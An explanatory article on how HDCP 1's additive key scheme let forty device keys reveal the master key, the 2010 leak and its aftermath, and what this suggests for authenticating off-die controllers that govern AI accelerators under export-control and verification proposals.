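# HDCP's Master-Key Leak and the Authentication of AI Chip Controllers

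## What was HDCP, and what would its counterpart in AI chips be?

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) is a copy-protection system for the link between two video devices, such as the cable from a disc player to a television. Intel developed it and published version 1.0 of the specification in February 2000. An Intel subsidiary, Digital Content Protection LLC, licenses it to manufacturers. The first generation, HDCP 1, depended on a single secret, the master key, from which the licensing body computed the keys inside every device. Researchers showed in 2001 that the keys of about forty devices would be enough to reconstruct the master key, and in 2010 somebody posted it on the internet. HDCP 2 has a different design.

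Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence rely on a similar handshake between an accelerator and a controller. Accelerators are the chips, such as data-centre GPUs, that do the heavy computation of training and running AI models. An accelerator would work at full speed only if it had authenticated an approved controller, using keys whose authority derives from the chip's manufacturer.

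### What HDCP protected

HDCP protects video "on the wire", as Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* put it within days of the 2010 posting. Intel's *High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (2000) covered one kind of connector, the Digital Visual Interface; HDMI and DisplayPort came later. The device that sends the video is the transmitter, and the one that accepts it is the receiver. A film on a Blu-ray disc has separate protection, and a broadcast or a stream may too. The function that decides whether the film may leave the disc and enter the transmitter is upstream of HDCP, and the glossary in Digital Content Protection LLC's *About DCP* places it outside the HDCP system.

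HDCP did two things on that last stretch of cable. It encrypted the video, so that anyone who tapped the cable would record nothing usable. It also admitted only licensed devices. Before sending protected content, the transmitter checked that the receiver held keys from the licensing body. Each protection needed the other to be effective. Without the licence check, a pirate could plug in a recorder that would receive the film as a television would. He could also record the film by tapping the cable to a licensed television if the transmitter sent it unencrypted.

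The second job also supported a licensing contract. A manufacturer that wants device keys has to sign Digital Content Protection LLC's *HDCP License Agreement* (2024), pay an annual fee and follow the attached rules on how its products behave and how well they resist tampering. According to the agreement, licensed products cannot operate without the keys, so the licensing body has leverage over every maker of televisions and players that wants to handle protected films. Stephen Balogh, the body's president, says it has more than 500 licensees and has issued over 11 billion keys.

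### Keys, signatures and certificates

A handful of ideas from cryptography recur in both halves of the subject.

A *shared secret* is a number that only the two devices on a link have, and they can use it as the key to scramble and unscramble everything they send. They have to arrive at this number over a cable that somebody may be tapping. In HDCP, each device combines its own secret with a number that the other sends openly, and if both hold genuine keys, the two calculations give the same result. The transmitter then reads a short value that the receiver has computed from its result and compares it with its own. A device with made-up keys would produce a different value and fail the check.

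The number a device sends openly and the secret it keeps form a *key pair*. Anyone may see the public key, but only that device should hold the private key. In HDCP 1, the public key is an identifier called the key selection vector (KSV), and the private key is the set of device keys that the licensing body computes from the KSV with the master key. In most modern systems, the device instead generates its private key at random, derives the public key from it, and keeps the private key secret. There is no master key that an outsider could use to compute the private key.

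A *digital signature* is a number that the holder of a private key attaches to a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed that exact message, but cannot use the public key to produce a signature. HDCP 1 used signatures only on its list of devices that transmitters should no longer accept. Every transmitter carried the licensing body's public key and used it to check the list's signature. HDCP 1 relied on the shared secret alone to prove a device's identity.

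Signatures can do that job too, with the help of certificates. A *certificate* is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device, or to a device of a particular class. To check it, the checker needs the signer's public key, which may itself come with a certificate from a higher signer, forming a *certificate chain*. At the top is the root key, a private signing key that its owner should guard carefully. The root key signs a certificate for, say, a factory's key, which then signs one for each device the factory makes. A checker with the root's public key built in can verify any device certified under that root by following the signatures up the chain, even if the device was made years after the checker. Because anyone can copy a certificate, the device must also prove that it holds the matching private key by signing a fresh random number from the checker. When two devices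 test each other this way, the procedure is called *mutual authentication*.

Besides signing a random number, an accelerator can sign measurements of itself, such as which firmware (the low-level code that runs on the device) it has loaded. This kind of signed report is called an *attestation*. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip that creates its own key pair in a dedicated security module, passes the public key to a verifier, and then signs such measurements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets controls for the enclosures where developers keep their models, calls for accelerators that can attest to a remote party and that authenticate each other before they exchange data, without having to trust the server around them.

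Finally, keys leak, so a system needs *revocation*, a way to make devices stop accepting a key that was previously valid. An HDCP device might never connect to a network, so the licensing body gave its list of revoked identifiers to the film companies, which distributed it with their films.

### Why control an AI chip at all?

The immediate reason for the United States is export control. Since October 2022 American companies have generally needed a government licence to sell advanced computing chips to China, as NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) recounts. The chips still reach China, some of them after a lawful sale to a buyer in a third country. Chinese firms have also rented time on chips in data centres abroad, a practice that the Commerce Department moved to restrict in November 2026. The think tank CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips*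 (2024) argued that export rules were hard to enforce and too broad, since a rule wide enough to stop smugglers also hurts American firms and their legitimate customers. A mechanism in the chip could single out the users the rule was meant for.

Congress has so far taken up the milder half of this idea in the Chip Security Act, which would make exporters of advanced AI chips track the chips' locations. The Act was not yet law in early December 2026, though Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that its backers had cleared the way to attach it to the annual defence bill. It would reveal a diverted chip without disabling it, as Infobae points out in *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). In the same article, Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, promises a stricter bill for 2027 that would require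 every advanced processor to verify a licence before going online.

Researchers tend to have a second purpose in mind, verifying agreements between states. A government that fears the misuse of powerful AI, or the loss of control over it, may still refuse to slow its own work if it cannot tell whether its rivals are slowing theirs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six approaches to checking compliance without exposing anyone's models or data. One uses features built into the chips, two use devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. Hardware is a natural place to look because an accelerator is a physical object that only a few companies know how to design and make, while people can copy data and algorithms at will. O'Gara and colleagues add that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced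 as of 2023, so rules aimed at them would leave almost all other computing unaffected.

### Why put the controller outside the chip?

A control is most secure inside the accelerator, where an owner can hardly reach it, but putting it there would take years. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build new governance hardware into all the leading designs, and that the previous generation of chips would stay useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after that. The total is roughly four to eight years from when a manufacturer starts work in earnest. Petrie and Aarne call the one-to-four-year figure a rough guess, and the total would grow if purchases of new chips slowed. Even *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes switches spread throughout the chip,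 says that new hardware takes years to design and longer to replace what is already running.

An off-die controller, a component in the server or network that is separate from the accelerator's own silicon, avoids much of that wait. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing a part that servers already have, such as the network card or the small management processor that controls the machine's power and monitors its health. Baker and colleagues say a main advantage of external devices is that inspectors could add some versions to existing chips. For hardware already sold, the only other option may be a firmware change. A controller that is smaller and simpler than an accelerator is also easier to audit, which matters a good deal if the country buying the chips distrusts the country that designed them.

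### The binding problem

All this assumes that the accelerator needs the controller, but accelerators sold today do not need one. If an accelerator runs equally well without an outside controller, an owner who dislikes the controller will remove it. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge this weakness, writing that retrofitted hardware "may be easier for an attacker to decouple" from the accelerator than built-in hardware. They also list the ease of swapping network cards as a point in favour of using them, but that ease lets an owner replace a governed card with an ordinary one.

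*Binding* means ensuring that the accelerator works slowly or not at all without an approved controller. One way to do this is through the wiring. *WADJET* (2026) describes a small accelerator on a reprogrammable chip, behind a gate that passes on only authorised jobs. Only the gate can reach the addresses of the accelerator's control registers, so software on the main processor cannot bypass it unless someone loads a different configuration onto the chip. The designers could lay out the gate and accelerator together, but nobody can change the circuits of a GPU already installed in a customer's rack.

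Both components could also be sealed in a tamper-resistant enclosure. Petrie and Aarne would have it permanently disable the accelerator if someone breaks in. They accept that a weaker enclosure that only shows signs of tampering would be enough if the aim is to *verify* what the chips have done and inspectors can visit. Full binding is for schemes meant to *limit* what the chips can do next.

The remaining way is cryptographic, and it is the one that resembles HDCP. The accelerator's own firmware would require proof that an approved controller is present before doing any work. Modern accelerators generally run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so an outside body could hardly add this requirement without the manufacturer's help. The keys would therefore probably be *vendor-rooted*, meaning that their authority would derive from a root key held by the manufacturer. CNAS thinks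 roughly this kind of firmware change is feasible for existing chips, as do Petrie and Aarne, though they have in mind a periodic licence more than a permanent companion device. None of this is in routine use for governance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the options, calls enforcement built into hardware still "largely theoretical".

### How the two systems correspond

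CNAS compares a chip's operating licence to the product licences that unlock commercial software. The closer comparison with HDCP below is an inference from how the two kinds of system work, not from the governance literature.

| HDCP | AI chip scheme | Role in both |
|---|---|---|
| Transmitter (a player) | Accelerator | Holds something valuable and releases it only after a successful check |
| Receiver (a television) | Off-die controller | Has to prove that it is an approved device |
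| Licensing body | Chip vendor | Issues or certifies the keys, and decides which to revoke |
| Protected video | Computing power | What an unapproved device fails to unlock |

The first two rows match the accelerator with the player and the controller with the receiver, because what matters for security is which side withholds and which side has to prove itself. This may look reversed, since the controller governs and the player checks. A pirate with HDCP's master key could build a receiver that players would accept as licensed. An attacker on an AI chip scheme would similarly build a counterfeit controller that accelerators accept as genuine and that lets its owner do anything he likes.

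The last row obscures a difference between the two schemes. HDCP withheld content from unapproved devices, whereas binding withholds the chip's own function from the person who bought it. A television that failed the HDCP check could not show the protected film, but it could still show anything that reached it unencrypted, and the player was unaffected. In the CNAS design, a chip without a valid licence would not run. The owner therefore has far more reason to break the scheme than a viewer had to break HDCP, and far more to lose when it misfires. Princeton CITP thought that HDCP's main practical effect had been to add "one more way in which your electronics could fail" to work with your television. The same kind of fault in a data centre would idle far more valuable hardware, which is why Petrie and Aarne make rare false alarms a design requirement.

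## How did HDCP authenticate devices, and why could forty keys break it?

An HDCP 1 transmitter authenticates a receiver in about a tenth of a second, and the two devices only have to add numbers and run a small cipher. This kept the circuits cheap, but it also let an attacker with forty devices' keys work out the master key using school algebra.

### The handshake

A KSV has forty bits, exactly twenty of which are ones, and comes with forty device keys, each a 56-bit number (about 17 decimal digits). The device at the other end uses the KSV to choose which of its own keys to add together. A one in position 5 means key 5 goes into the sum, and a zero means it stays out. *Making and Breaking HDCP Handshakes* (Princeton CITP, 2006) calls the KSV an "addition rule".

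In Intel's specification the exchange runs as follows.

1. The transmitter sends its KSV and a new 64-bit pseudo-random number. The receiver answers with its own KSV.
2. The transmitter checks that the receiver's KSV has twenty ones and twenty zeros.
3. Each device adds up the twenty device keys of its own that the other's KSV selects, and drops whatever overflows 56 bits. If both sets of keys are genuine, the two totals are equal, and this total is the shared secret.
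4. Each device feeds the shared secret and the random number into HDCP's cipher, which produces a key for encrypting the video and a 16-bit check value.
5. The transmitter reads the receiver's check value, which has to be ready within 100 milliseconds, and compares it with its own.
6. The transmitter verifies the signature on the revocation list and looks for the receiver's KSV there. If the KSV is absent, protected video can start.

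Dropping the overflow in step 3 amounts to arithmetic modulo 2⁵⁶, in which only the remainder after division by 2⁵⁶ counts. With v for a KSV and u for a set of device keys, the handshake between devices A and B depends on this equation:

`u_A · v_B = u_B · v_A  (mod 2^56)`

The dot denotes a dot product, which multiplies the two lists position by position and adds the results. Since a KSV contains only zeros and ones, the multiplication just selects which keys to add. In the worked example in Intel's appendix, two test devices add different selections of twenty keys and get the same hexadecimal total, 5309c7d22fcecc.

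Someone tapping the cable sees the two KSVs, the random number and the check value, but not the total. The check value is short, so a receiver with made-up keys would match it by chance about once in 65,000 tries. The transmitter therefore keeps checking after the video starts.

The handshake tests only the receiver, which compares nothing and contributes no random number of its own. Two of the attacks in *Four Simple Cryptographic Attacks on HDCP* (Irwin, 2001) work without the master key. In one, an attacker could record everything a player sends during a film and later feed the recording to the same television, which would decrypt it as before. The other exploits the player's random number, which depends on how long the player has been switched on when the handshake begins. By controlling that interval, an attacker could make the same number come up twice and record a black screen the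 first time and a film the second. Both recordings would have the same encryption, so the attacker could cancel it out.

### Repeaters and later checks

In HDCP, an amplifier or splitter between the player and the screen is a *repeater*, which acts as a receiver towards the player and as a transmitter towards the screen. One player can feed up to seven levels of repeaters and 128 devices in all. The repeater runs the handshake with each device below it, collects their KSVs and passes the list up. The player needs the list because only the player has to check for revoked devices.

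A pirate might try to remove a revoked KSV from the list on its way to the player. To prevent this, the repeater attaches a hash, a short fingerprint that it computes from the list and a secret value from its handshake with the player. The player computes its own fingerprint and stops if the two differ. It also stops if the list takes more than five seconds to arrive. Intel allowed 600 milliseconds for each level, or 4.2 seconds for all seven.

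While protected video is playing, both ends compute a new cipher key before every frame and a new 16-bit check value at every 128th frame. The transmitter reads the receiver's value every two seconds. If the value is wrong, or takes more than a quarter of a second to arrive, the transmitter treats the link as unauthenticated, so even a lawful set-up can lose its picture because of a delay. If one screen connected through a repeater drops out, the repeater's link to the player fails too.

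In 2003 Intel drafted version 1.1, which extended HDCP to HDMI cables and let devices run the link check more often than every two seconds. The draft did not change how devices add their keys together, and neither did version 1.4. Intel's guide to its HDMI circuits describes hardware that loads forty 56-bit device keys and a 40-bit KSV, as in 2000.

### Why the two sums agree

A player and a television from different factories reach the same total because both sets of device keys come from the master key, a table of 40 rows and 40 columns. To make a device's keys, the licensing body adds together the twenty columns where the device's KSV has a one, and each row's sum is one key. The player then adds up the twenty of its keys that the television's KSV selects. Its total is the sum of the 400 numbers where the player's twenty columns cross the television's twenty rows. The television's total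 is the sum of the numbers at the same positions with rows and columns swapped. If the table is symmetric, so that row 3, column 7 holds the same number as row 7, column 3, the two totals are equal.

The arrangement is useful because the devices need no network connection to authenticate, and the licensing body does not have to know in advance which ones will be connected. For example, a television made in 2009 can authenticate to a player made in 2002.

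Rolf Blom had described a very similar scheme in papers from 1982 and 1984, as an alternative to the public-key methods that were then new. *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues, 2001), the fullest of the early analyses, credits him with seeing at once that users might pool their keys. He looked for the design that would withstand the most colluders for a given amount of storage in each device, and HDCP reaches the limit he derived. Each device stores forty numbers, and forty colluders can break the system. To survive a million colluders, every device would have to store a million numbers. Such a scheme suits a small group whose members can protect their keys, but HDCP put the keys into consumer electronics, which anyone could buy in quantity and take apart.

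### Ten thousand gates

HDCP's designers told Crosby and colleagues that they had meant it to fit in fewer than 10,000 logic gates, the basic building blocks of a digital chip. The standard public-key methods of the time were too big for that. Crosby and colleagues found a ready-made 18,000-gate circuit for RSA, a widely used public-key method, and a cipher that took 3,000 gates. With a generous 9,000 for the rest of HDCP, a secure system would have needed just under 30,000.

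How much money this saved is unclear. Princeton CITP's *HDCP* (2006) put the cost at up to about $100 per 10,000 gates, and possibly far less. A reader who built chips replied that his designs of over a million gates cost less than half that in total. A state-of-the-art microprocessor in 2001 had tens of millions of gates, according to Princeton CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better*, so the gate budget looks tight even for its time.

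Princeton CITP thought the designers probably knew what they were giving up. It admitted it had no proof, but the handshake closely resembles offline Diffie-Hellman, a standard method in which each device also combines its own private number with the other's public one. Diffie-Hellman uses powers instead of sums, and nobody knows a practical way to solve the resulting equations.

Diffie-Hellman alone would not have shown that a device was licensed, because anybody can make a working key pair. The licensing body would also have had to certify approved devices' public keys, and transmitters would have had to check those certificates. In HDCP the addition also served as the licence check, since only the holder of the master key was supposed to be able to make working keys. Avoiding the extra work mattered in a cheap television chip of 2000, but would matter far less in a large modern processor.

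### A toy version with three keys

A system with three device keys instead of forty is small enough to break by hand. All its arithmetic is modulo 17, so that 18 becomes 1 and 22 becomes 5. It drops the rule that a KSV has as many ones as zeros, which no three-bit KSV could satisfy. The master key is this table:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Row 2 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
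| Row 3 | 2 | 6 | 5 |

The licensing body issues keys to three devices by adding the columns that each KSV selects.

| Device | KSV | Columns added | Device keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | 1 and 2 | (8, 6, 8) |
| B | (0, 1, 1) | 2 and 3 | (7, 7, 11) |
| C | (1, 0, 1) | 1 and 3 | (5, 11, 7) |

When A meets B, A uses B's KSV to select its own second and third keys and adds them, 6 + 8 = 14. B uses A's KSV to select its own first and second keys and adds them, 7 + 7 = 14. The sums match, and neither device has revealed a key.

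Now suppose that an attacker has bought all three devices and extracted their keys. He adds the KSVs of A and C and subtracts B's:

`(1, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 1) - (0, 1, 1) = (2, 0, 0)`

He does the same with the device keys:

`(8, 6, 8) + (5, 11, 7) - (7, 7, 11) = (6, 10, 4)`

A device with the KSV (2, 0, 0) would hold twice the first column of the master key, so halving the result gives the first column, (3, 5, 2). A's keys are the sum of the first two columns, so he subtracts the first to get the second, (5, 1, 6). From C's keys he gets the third, (2, 6, 5), which completes the master key.

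He can then invent a device D with the KSV (1, 1, 1), which the licensing body has never issued. Adding all three columns gives D the keys (10, 12, 13). When D connects to A, D adds its first and second keys and gets 22, which is 5 modulo 17. A adds all three of its keys, 8 + 6 + 8, and also gets 5, so it cannot tell that D is a forgery.

The attacker can reach D's keys without reconstructing the table first. He calls them x, y and z and imagines D meeting each of the devices he has opened. In each imagined handshake he can work out the opened device's total, and D's total has to equal it:

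`with A:  x + y = 5`
`with B:  y + z = 8`
`with C:  x + z = 6`

Solving three equations in three unknowns gives 10, 12 and 13 again. *Apparent HDCP authentication protocol weaknesses* (Crosby, 2001), the first public note on the flaw, presented the attack this way. It would work as well on a television in somebody else's house, since the attacker only has to know one thing about the television, its KSV, which it sends to anyone who requests it.

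### From three devices to forty

Both versions of the attack depend on the handshake being *linear*. If one KSV is a sum of others, the same sum of their device keys will work with it. In the full system, an attacker needs forty key pairs whose KSVs *span* all the rest, so he can make any valid KSV by adding and subtracting multiples of them. Crosby and colleagues reported that, with such a set, any desktop computer of 2001 could recover the master secret in a few seconds.

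An attacker did not have to know how the licensing body generated its keys, which the specification does not describe. Suppose a KSV is some combination of KSVs whose device keys the attacker holds. Each of those devices reaches matching totals with every genuine device, so the same combination of their keys must do so too. This argument relies only on the rule that all genuine devices have to reach matching totals. Any method of issuing keys that obeys the rule is therefore equivalent to a 40-by-40 table, which the attacker can solve for even if the method is secret.

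In the toy example, which works modulo 17, only one number gives 6 when doubled, but modulo 2⁵⁶ there are always two candidates, so each halving leaves one bit of the answer unknown. Every KSV also has twenty ones, so the entries of any combination of KSVs add up to a multiple of four. The attacker therefore can never produce (1, 0, 0, ...) to isolate a single column, as he did above. The table he recovers may differ from the original, but if he has a spanning set, it still produces working device keys for every valid KSV, which is enough to forge devices.

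Forty devices picked at random will often fail to span, because some of their KSVs are combinations of the others. Crosby and colleagues drew 10,000 random sets of each size and counted how many contained a spanning forty:

| Devices collected | 40 | 42 | 44 | 46 | 48 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a spanning set | .295 | .773 | .940 | .982 | .997 | .999 |

The chance rises quickly because only the last few gaps are hard to fill. By Crosby's rule of thumb, a new device is redundant about half the time when one dimension is missing, a quarter of the time when two are missing, and so on. An attacker would therefore need about 42 devices on average. Irwin estimated about 73 from 1,000 trials, but that is hard to reconcile with the rule or the table and is probably too high. The difference hardly matters in practice because an attacker can read the public KSVs first, choose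 forty that span the space, and open only those devices.

### Where forty keys could come from

Crosby and colleagues listed several ways an attacker could get forty keys. He could break open forty devices, reverse-engineer forty video programs for personal computers, which also carried keys, or buy the keys. The licence of the time offered manufacturers 10,000 key pairs for $16,000, or $1.60 each, so forty made up $64 of a standard order. The licensing body was therefore selling every licensee enough keys to work out the master secret, and relying on a contract to stop them. One dishonest employee at any of those companies could have exposed it.

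Each pair of devices shares a 56-bit secret, and others had already shown that a determined attacker could find a key of that length by trying every possibility. Using Irwin's method, an attacker could record a few seconds of encrypted video from a pair of devices, without opening either one, and search for their shared secret offline. Pairing one device with forty well-chosen partners and searching for each shared secret would give forty equations for that device's keys. Doing this for forty devices would take 1,600 searches. Because of the lost bits, the attacker would be left with about 256 candidates for any new shared secret, few enough to try in seconds. The searches would have taken a long time on the computers of 2001, and Irwin concluded that HDCP might last a few years, probably until "everyone had locked into the system".

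In *Dutch crypto whiz broke dig-vid scheme*, McCullagh (2001) circulated a press report with another estimate. Niels Ferguson, a Dutch cryptographer, had announced at a hackers' conference that an experienced person could recover the master key in two weeks with four ordinary PCs and fifty HDCP displays.

Nobody could check Ferguson's work, because he withheld his paper on HDCP's weaknesses. Intel had not threatened him, but Ferguson (2001) explained in *Censorship in action* that he feared prosecution or a lawsuit under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the American law against breaking copy protection. He had done all the work in Amsterdam, but Ferguson (2001) stated in a sworn declaration that he still believed he could be arrested if he visited the United States after his results had reached it.

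His silence did little to keep the flaw secret. Crosby had posted his note in May 2001, warning that he might be "an idiot" who had made a mistake. Irwin's paper came out that summer. When Crosby and colleagues presented theirs at a workshop in November, Crosby counted at least four independent discoveries and described his own as a "20-minute straightforward application of 40-year-old math". He also said he did not expect to analyse any more such schemes while the DMCA stood in its current form. Since several people found the flaw within months using methods from a first course in linear algebra, others probably found it too and kept quiet.

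### Why revocation could not contain the damage

Under the licence, the licensing body could revoke a KSV if the matching device keys had leaked, or if the US National Security Agency asked it to. This works well against a single leak. If a pirate extracts one television's keys and builds them into a thousand recorders, adding that television's KSV to the revocation list blocks all of them.

But revoked device keys are as useful for solving the equations as valid ones, so the licensing body could put all forty devices on its revocation list and the attacker would still recover the master key. Irwin called the list "virtually useless" for this reason. Crosby had reached much the same conclusion in May. He estimated that each new independent leak roughly doubled the number of device keys an attacker could forge, so a proper list would have to ban every combination of the leaked KSVs. After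 forty leaks, that could mean banning every device in existence.

An attacker with the master key can easily forge a device's credentials by choosing any forty-bit KSV with twenty ones and computing the matching device keys. There are about 138 billion such KSVs, so the attacker can switch to another if the licensing body revokes one, and could give every unit sold its own. The attacker can also copy the KSV of a real television, in which case revoking it would cut off the television's innocent owner too.

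The licensing body might have tried to make forging harder by issuing KSVs only from a restricted family, so that few unissued KSVs belonged to it. Finding a new KSV that has twenty ones and belongs to the family is hard in general, and would become impractical if KSVs were long enough. But with only forty bits, an attacker could check every possibility, about a trillion at most.

Crosby and colleagues also described an attack, *parroting*, that makes the list irrelevant. The counterfeit receiver contains the recovered master key and has no KSV of its own. When a transmitter sends its KSV, the counterfeit sends the same one back and computes the device keys for it on the spot. In the toy system, A would send (1, 1, 0) and receive the same KSV in reply. The counterfeit would derive the keys (8, 6, 8) and add the first two to get 14, and A would get the same result from its own keys. HDCP did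 not require a device to check whether the KSV it received was its own. The licensing body could stop the counterfeit from working with a given player only by revoking the player's KSV.

Parroting works only if the licensing body uses the same table in the same way for transmitters and receivers, and the specification does not make clear whether it does. Under the definitions in Intel's 2003 draft, a transmitter's KSV is unique among transmitters and a receiver's among receivers, which would be consistent with two separate series. Even if parroting fails, the attacker can place his device between a player and a genuine television, read the television's KSV and present it as his own. The paper's other attacks do not depend on how the licensing body treats the two kinds of device.

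### Why signing the KSVs would not have saved it

An obvious repair would be to have the licensing body sign each KSV and make devices exchange the signed versions. A forger could still compute device keys for a KSV he made up, but he could not produce the signature, so transmitters would reject his device. This repair stops only the forging of new identities, and Crosby and colleagues concluded that it "accomplishes very little".

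An eavesdropper would still see both signed KSVs pass along the cable. He could use either one with the master key to compute that device's keys, derive the shared secret and decrypt the video. A cloner could copy a genuine television's public signed KSV and calculate the matching keys. A parroting device would send back the transmitter's own KSV with its signature. In all these cases the signature is genuine and the transmitter correctly accepts it. The signature proves only that the licensing body issued the KSV. The transmitter still has to rely on device keys to confirm that the device presenting the KSV is the one that received it, and the attacker can calculate those keys.

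Longer KSVs would have failed in a similar way. If each device held eighty keys, an attacker would need about eighty key pairs instead of forty, and the calculation would still be trivial.

So a lasting repair had to replace the addition, and Crosby and colleagues recommended abandoning HDCP's cryptography for standard methods. The first version of the specification was then less than two years old, and television makers had not yet adopted it widely. Even so, Princeton CITP wrote in 2006 that, as far as it could tell, the paper had not changed Hollywood's plans. CITP expected someone to extract the master key's 1,600 numbers and publish them within a few years, as happened in September 2010.

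## What happened after the master key was published in 2010?

On 13 September 2010 an anonymous user posted the HDCP master key on Pastebin, a website for sharing text, as BGR reported later that week. The post began with a plea to "mirror this text" and contained the key's 1,600 numbers and brief instructions for computing device keys from them. A Twitter account named "Intel Global PR" spread the link, according to *HDCP master key is valid, encryption is now "only token protection"*. Intel tested the numbers and confirmed on 16 September that they were genuine. Its spokesman, Tom Waldrop, told Fox News that device keys computed from the post worked with those Intel's own system produced (*HDTV Code Crack Is Real, Intel Confirms*).

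The instructions also cleared up a detail that Intel's specification had left open. *HDCP Master Key Confirmed; Blu-ray Content Vulnerable* (fhatara, 2010), a blog post from that Friday, copies a news report that contains them. A transmitter's keys come from adding rows of the table and a receiver's from adding columns, so the two have separate series of keys. The table therefore does not have to be symmetric like the one in the toy example, and the published table is not. The two totals still agree because both devices add the numbers where the transmitter's rows cross the receiver's columns. An attacker can recover the whole table from forty suitable transmitters and then use it to compute receivers' keys too.

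### How somebody got the key

Intel said it did not know who had posted the key or how they had obtained it, TechSpot reported. But Waldrop told a Washington television station that Intel believed somebody had generated the key on a computer and that no insider had leaked it, according to *Intel Confirms HDCP Master Key for Blu-ray Is Real* (Mastis, 2010). This was plausible because only a few people at the licensing body had access to the master key, whereas anybody could buy forty devices and apply the method that Crosby and others had described in 2001.

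Two hardware hackers have since claimed responsibility for the leak. They told their story on 28 December 2024 at 38C3, a hackers' congress in Germany. In the programme entry, 38C3's *The master key* (2024), they say they used public sources and "cheapish hardware". According to their slides, *The Master Key* (segher and Wanda, 2024), they first found seven to nine key pairs in public firmware updates, which was far too few. A colleague then bought about 45 graphics cards from an online shop. The group extracted the keys and returned the cards, and they made a profit because the shop refunded the current price instead of the price they had paid. They offered the master key to WikiLeaks, which turned it down, and then put it on Pastebin.

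Nobody seems to have independently confirmed the speakers' account, but it fits the mathematics. According to Crosby and colleagues, 45 random devices would contain a spanning forty more than 90% of the time, and the keys from the firmware updates would have improved the odds. The equations also leave a few bits of the table undetermined. The speakers say they filled these with random numbers so that nobody could work out which devices they had used. They also gave the starting value of their random-number generator, which might let somebody test the claim against the published table.

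If the account is true, the keys came from a narrow range of products. The flaw that exposed them affected three Nvidia chips, and Nvidia had fixed it in a later generation before the hackers began looking. HDCP had several hundred licensees, but an attacker needed only one weak product line, as long as each unit carried different keys.

### Nine years without a replacement

In the report that fhatara copied, Crosby said of the leak, "I am not surprised." By 2010, HDCP fit the usual explanation for leaving a flawed standard alone, which is that too many people already own devices that use it. That explanation hardly applies to 2001, when television makers had yet to adopt HDCP widely and changing it would have been comparatively cheap.

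Edward Felten, the computer scientist who wrote Princeton CITP's posts on HDCP, gave a different explanation in 2006. A secure design needed about 20,000 more logic gates in every device. It would have closed one route for pirates but left easier ones open, and Felten presumed that the film companies did not think this worth paying for. A commenter on his post added that manufacturers paid for the circuits and had an incentive to provide only enough security for the studios to agree to release films.

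Some people in the business may not have understood the danger. In the week of the leak, a man who had written a book on digital rights management insisted in the comments on Techdirt's *Intel Confirms HDCP Master Key Is Out* that HDCP had no master key. He argued that Hollywood would never have agreed to one.

Meanwhile the number of devices grew, and regulators and companies made decisions that relied on HDCP. Cablefax's *The High Def Security Crack* recounts that the US communications regulator, the FCC, approved HDCP for the outputs of set-top boxes in 2004. In May 2010, four months before the leak, the FCC let studios restrict films released ahead of their DVDs to protected outputs, which cut off some older televisions. A self-described HDMI developer, commenting on Princeton CITP's account of the leak, thought cable and satellite companies would resist any upgrade because they had planned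 to use their set-top boxes for ten years or more.

No manufacturer could have fixed the problem alone. A player that required a better handshake could not have shown protected content on televisions already in people's homes, and its maker would have faced the complaints. Accepting the old handshake as well would have kept the old weakness. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Checkmate! RUB researchers outsmart copy protection HDCP* (2011) made this point about HDCP 2, which Intel was by then offering, saying that the flaw would remain a problem for years because the new system was backward compatible.

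### What the leak destroyed and what it left

The leak was a *class break*, a single compromise that defeats every device of a kind with little further work for each one. Felten called HDCP "a dead letter, as far as security is concerned". Eavesdroppers could now decrypt the video on any HDCP 1 link. Someone who had recorded an encrypted film and its handshake in 2005 could also decrypt it in 2010.

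The licence check failed too, and so did revocation, as Audioholics' *HDCP Master Key Cracked with $267 Custom Board* noted. In fhatara's copied report, Irwin pointed out that a recorder could pose as a repeater, pass the film on to the television as usual and keep a copy. He expected the engineering to take some time, but said "no information barrier" remained.

After the leak, licensees were still bound by contract to follow the rules on copying and tamper resistance, and Intel could still sue them if they did not. The DMCA still forbade outsiders to break the protection. Intel relied on both the contracts and the DMCA in its public response. Waldrop told Fox News that HDCP depended on its licensing agreements and that there were "legal enforcement methods" for those who implemented it improperly. He also threatened legal action against anyone who built a circumvention device. Boing Boing's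 *Intel threatens lawsuits against HDCP jailbreakers* (2010) mocked the phrasing of that threat.

Most manufacturers had no reason to give up their HDCP licences. A large television company gains little by saving the licence fee if a court can then bar its products from the American market. Felten expected mainstream makers to keep taking licences, perhaps with a few more liberties, and Intel told reporters that its several hundred licensees would continue. They seem to have done so. However, today's count of more than 500 licensees probably reflects HDCP 2 as well, so it doesn't show how many would have stayed for the broken version alone.

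### Did a pirate need a custom chip?

Intel's other reassurance was about the cost of using the key. Waldrop told Fox News that anyone who wanted to use it would have to "implement it in silicon", which meant making a chip and building it into a device. He was more certain in some interviews than in others. Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak* reported that Intel did not believe the key could be used in software. In the report that fhatara copied, Waldrop called a software decoder unlikely but added, "I'd never say never". In Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol*, he said that hardware would be necessary "in most cases" and that building it was not trivial.

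*Master HDCP Key Cracked* (Schneier, 2010) repeated a press passage making the same claim about custom hardware, and readers of Schneier's security blog objected within the hour. One estimated that a chip designed from scratch would cost about $30 million, but said that a programmable board costing $300 to $500 could do the job. Another predicted that usable software would appear within six months.

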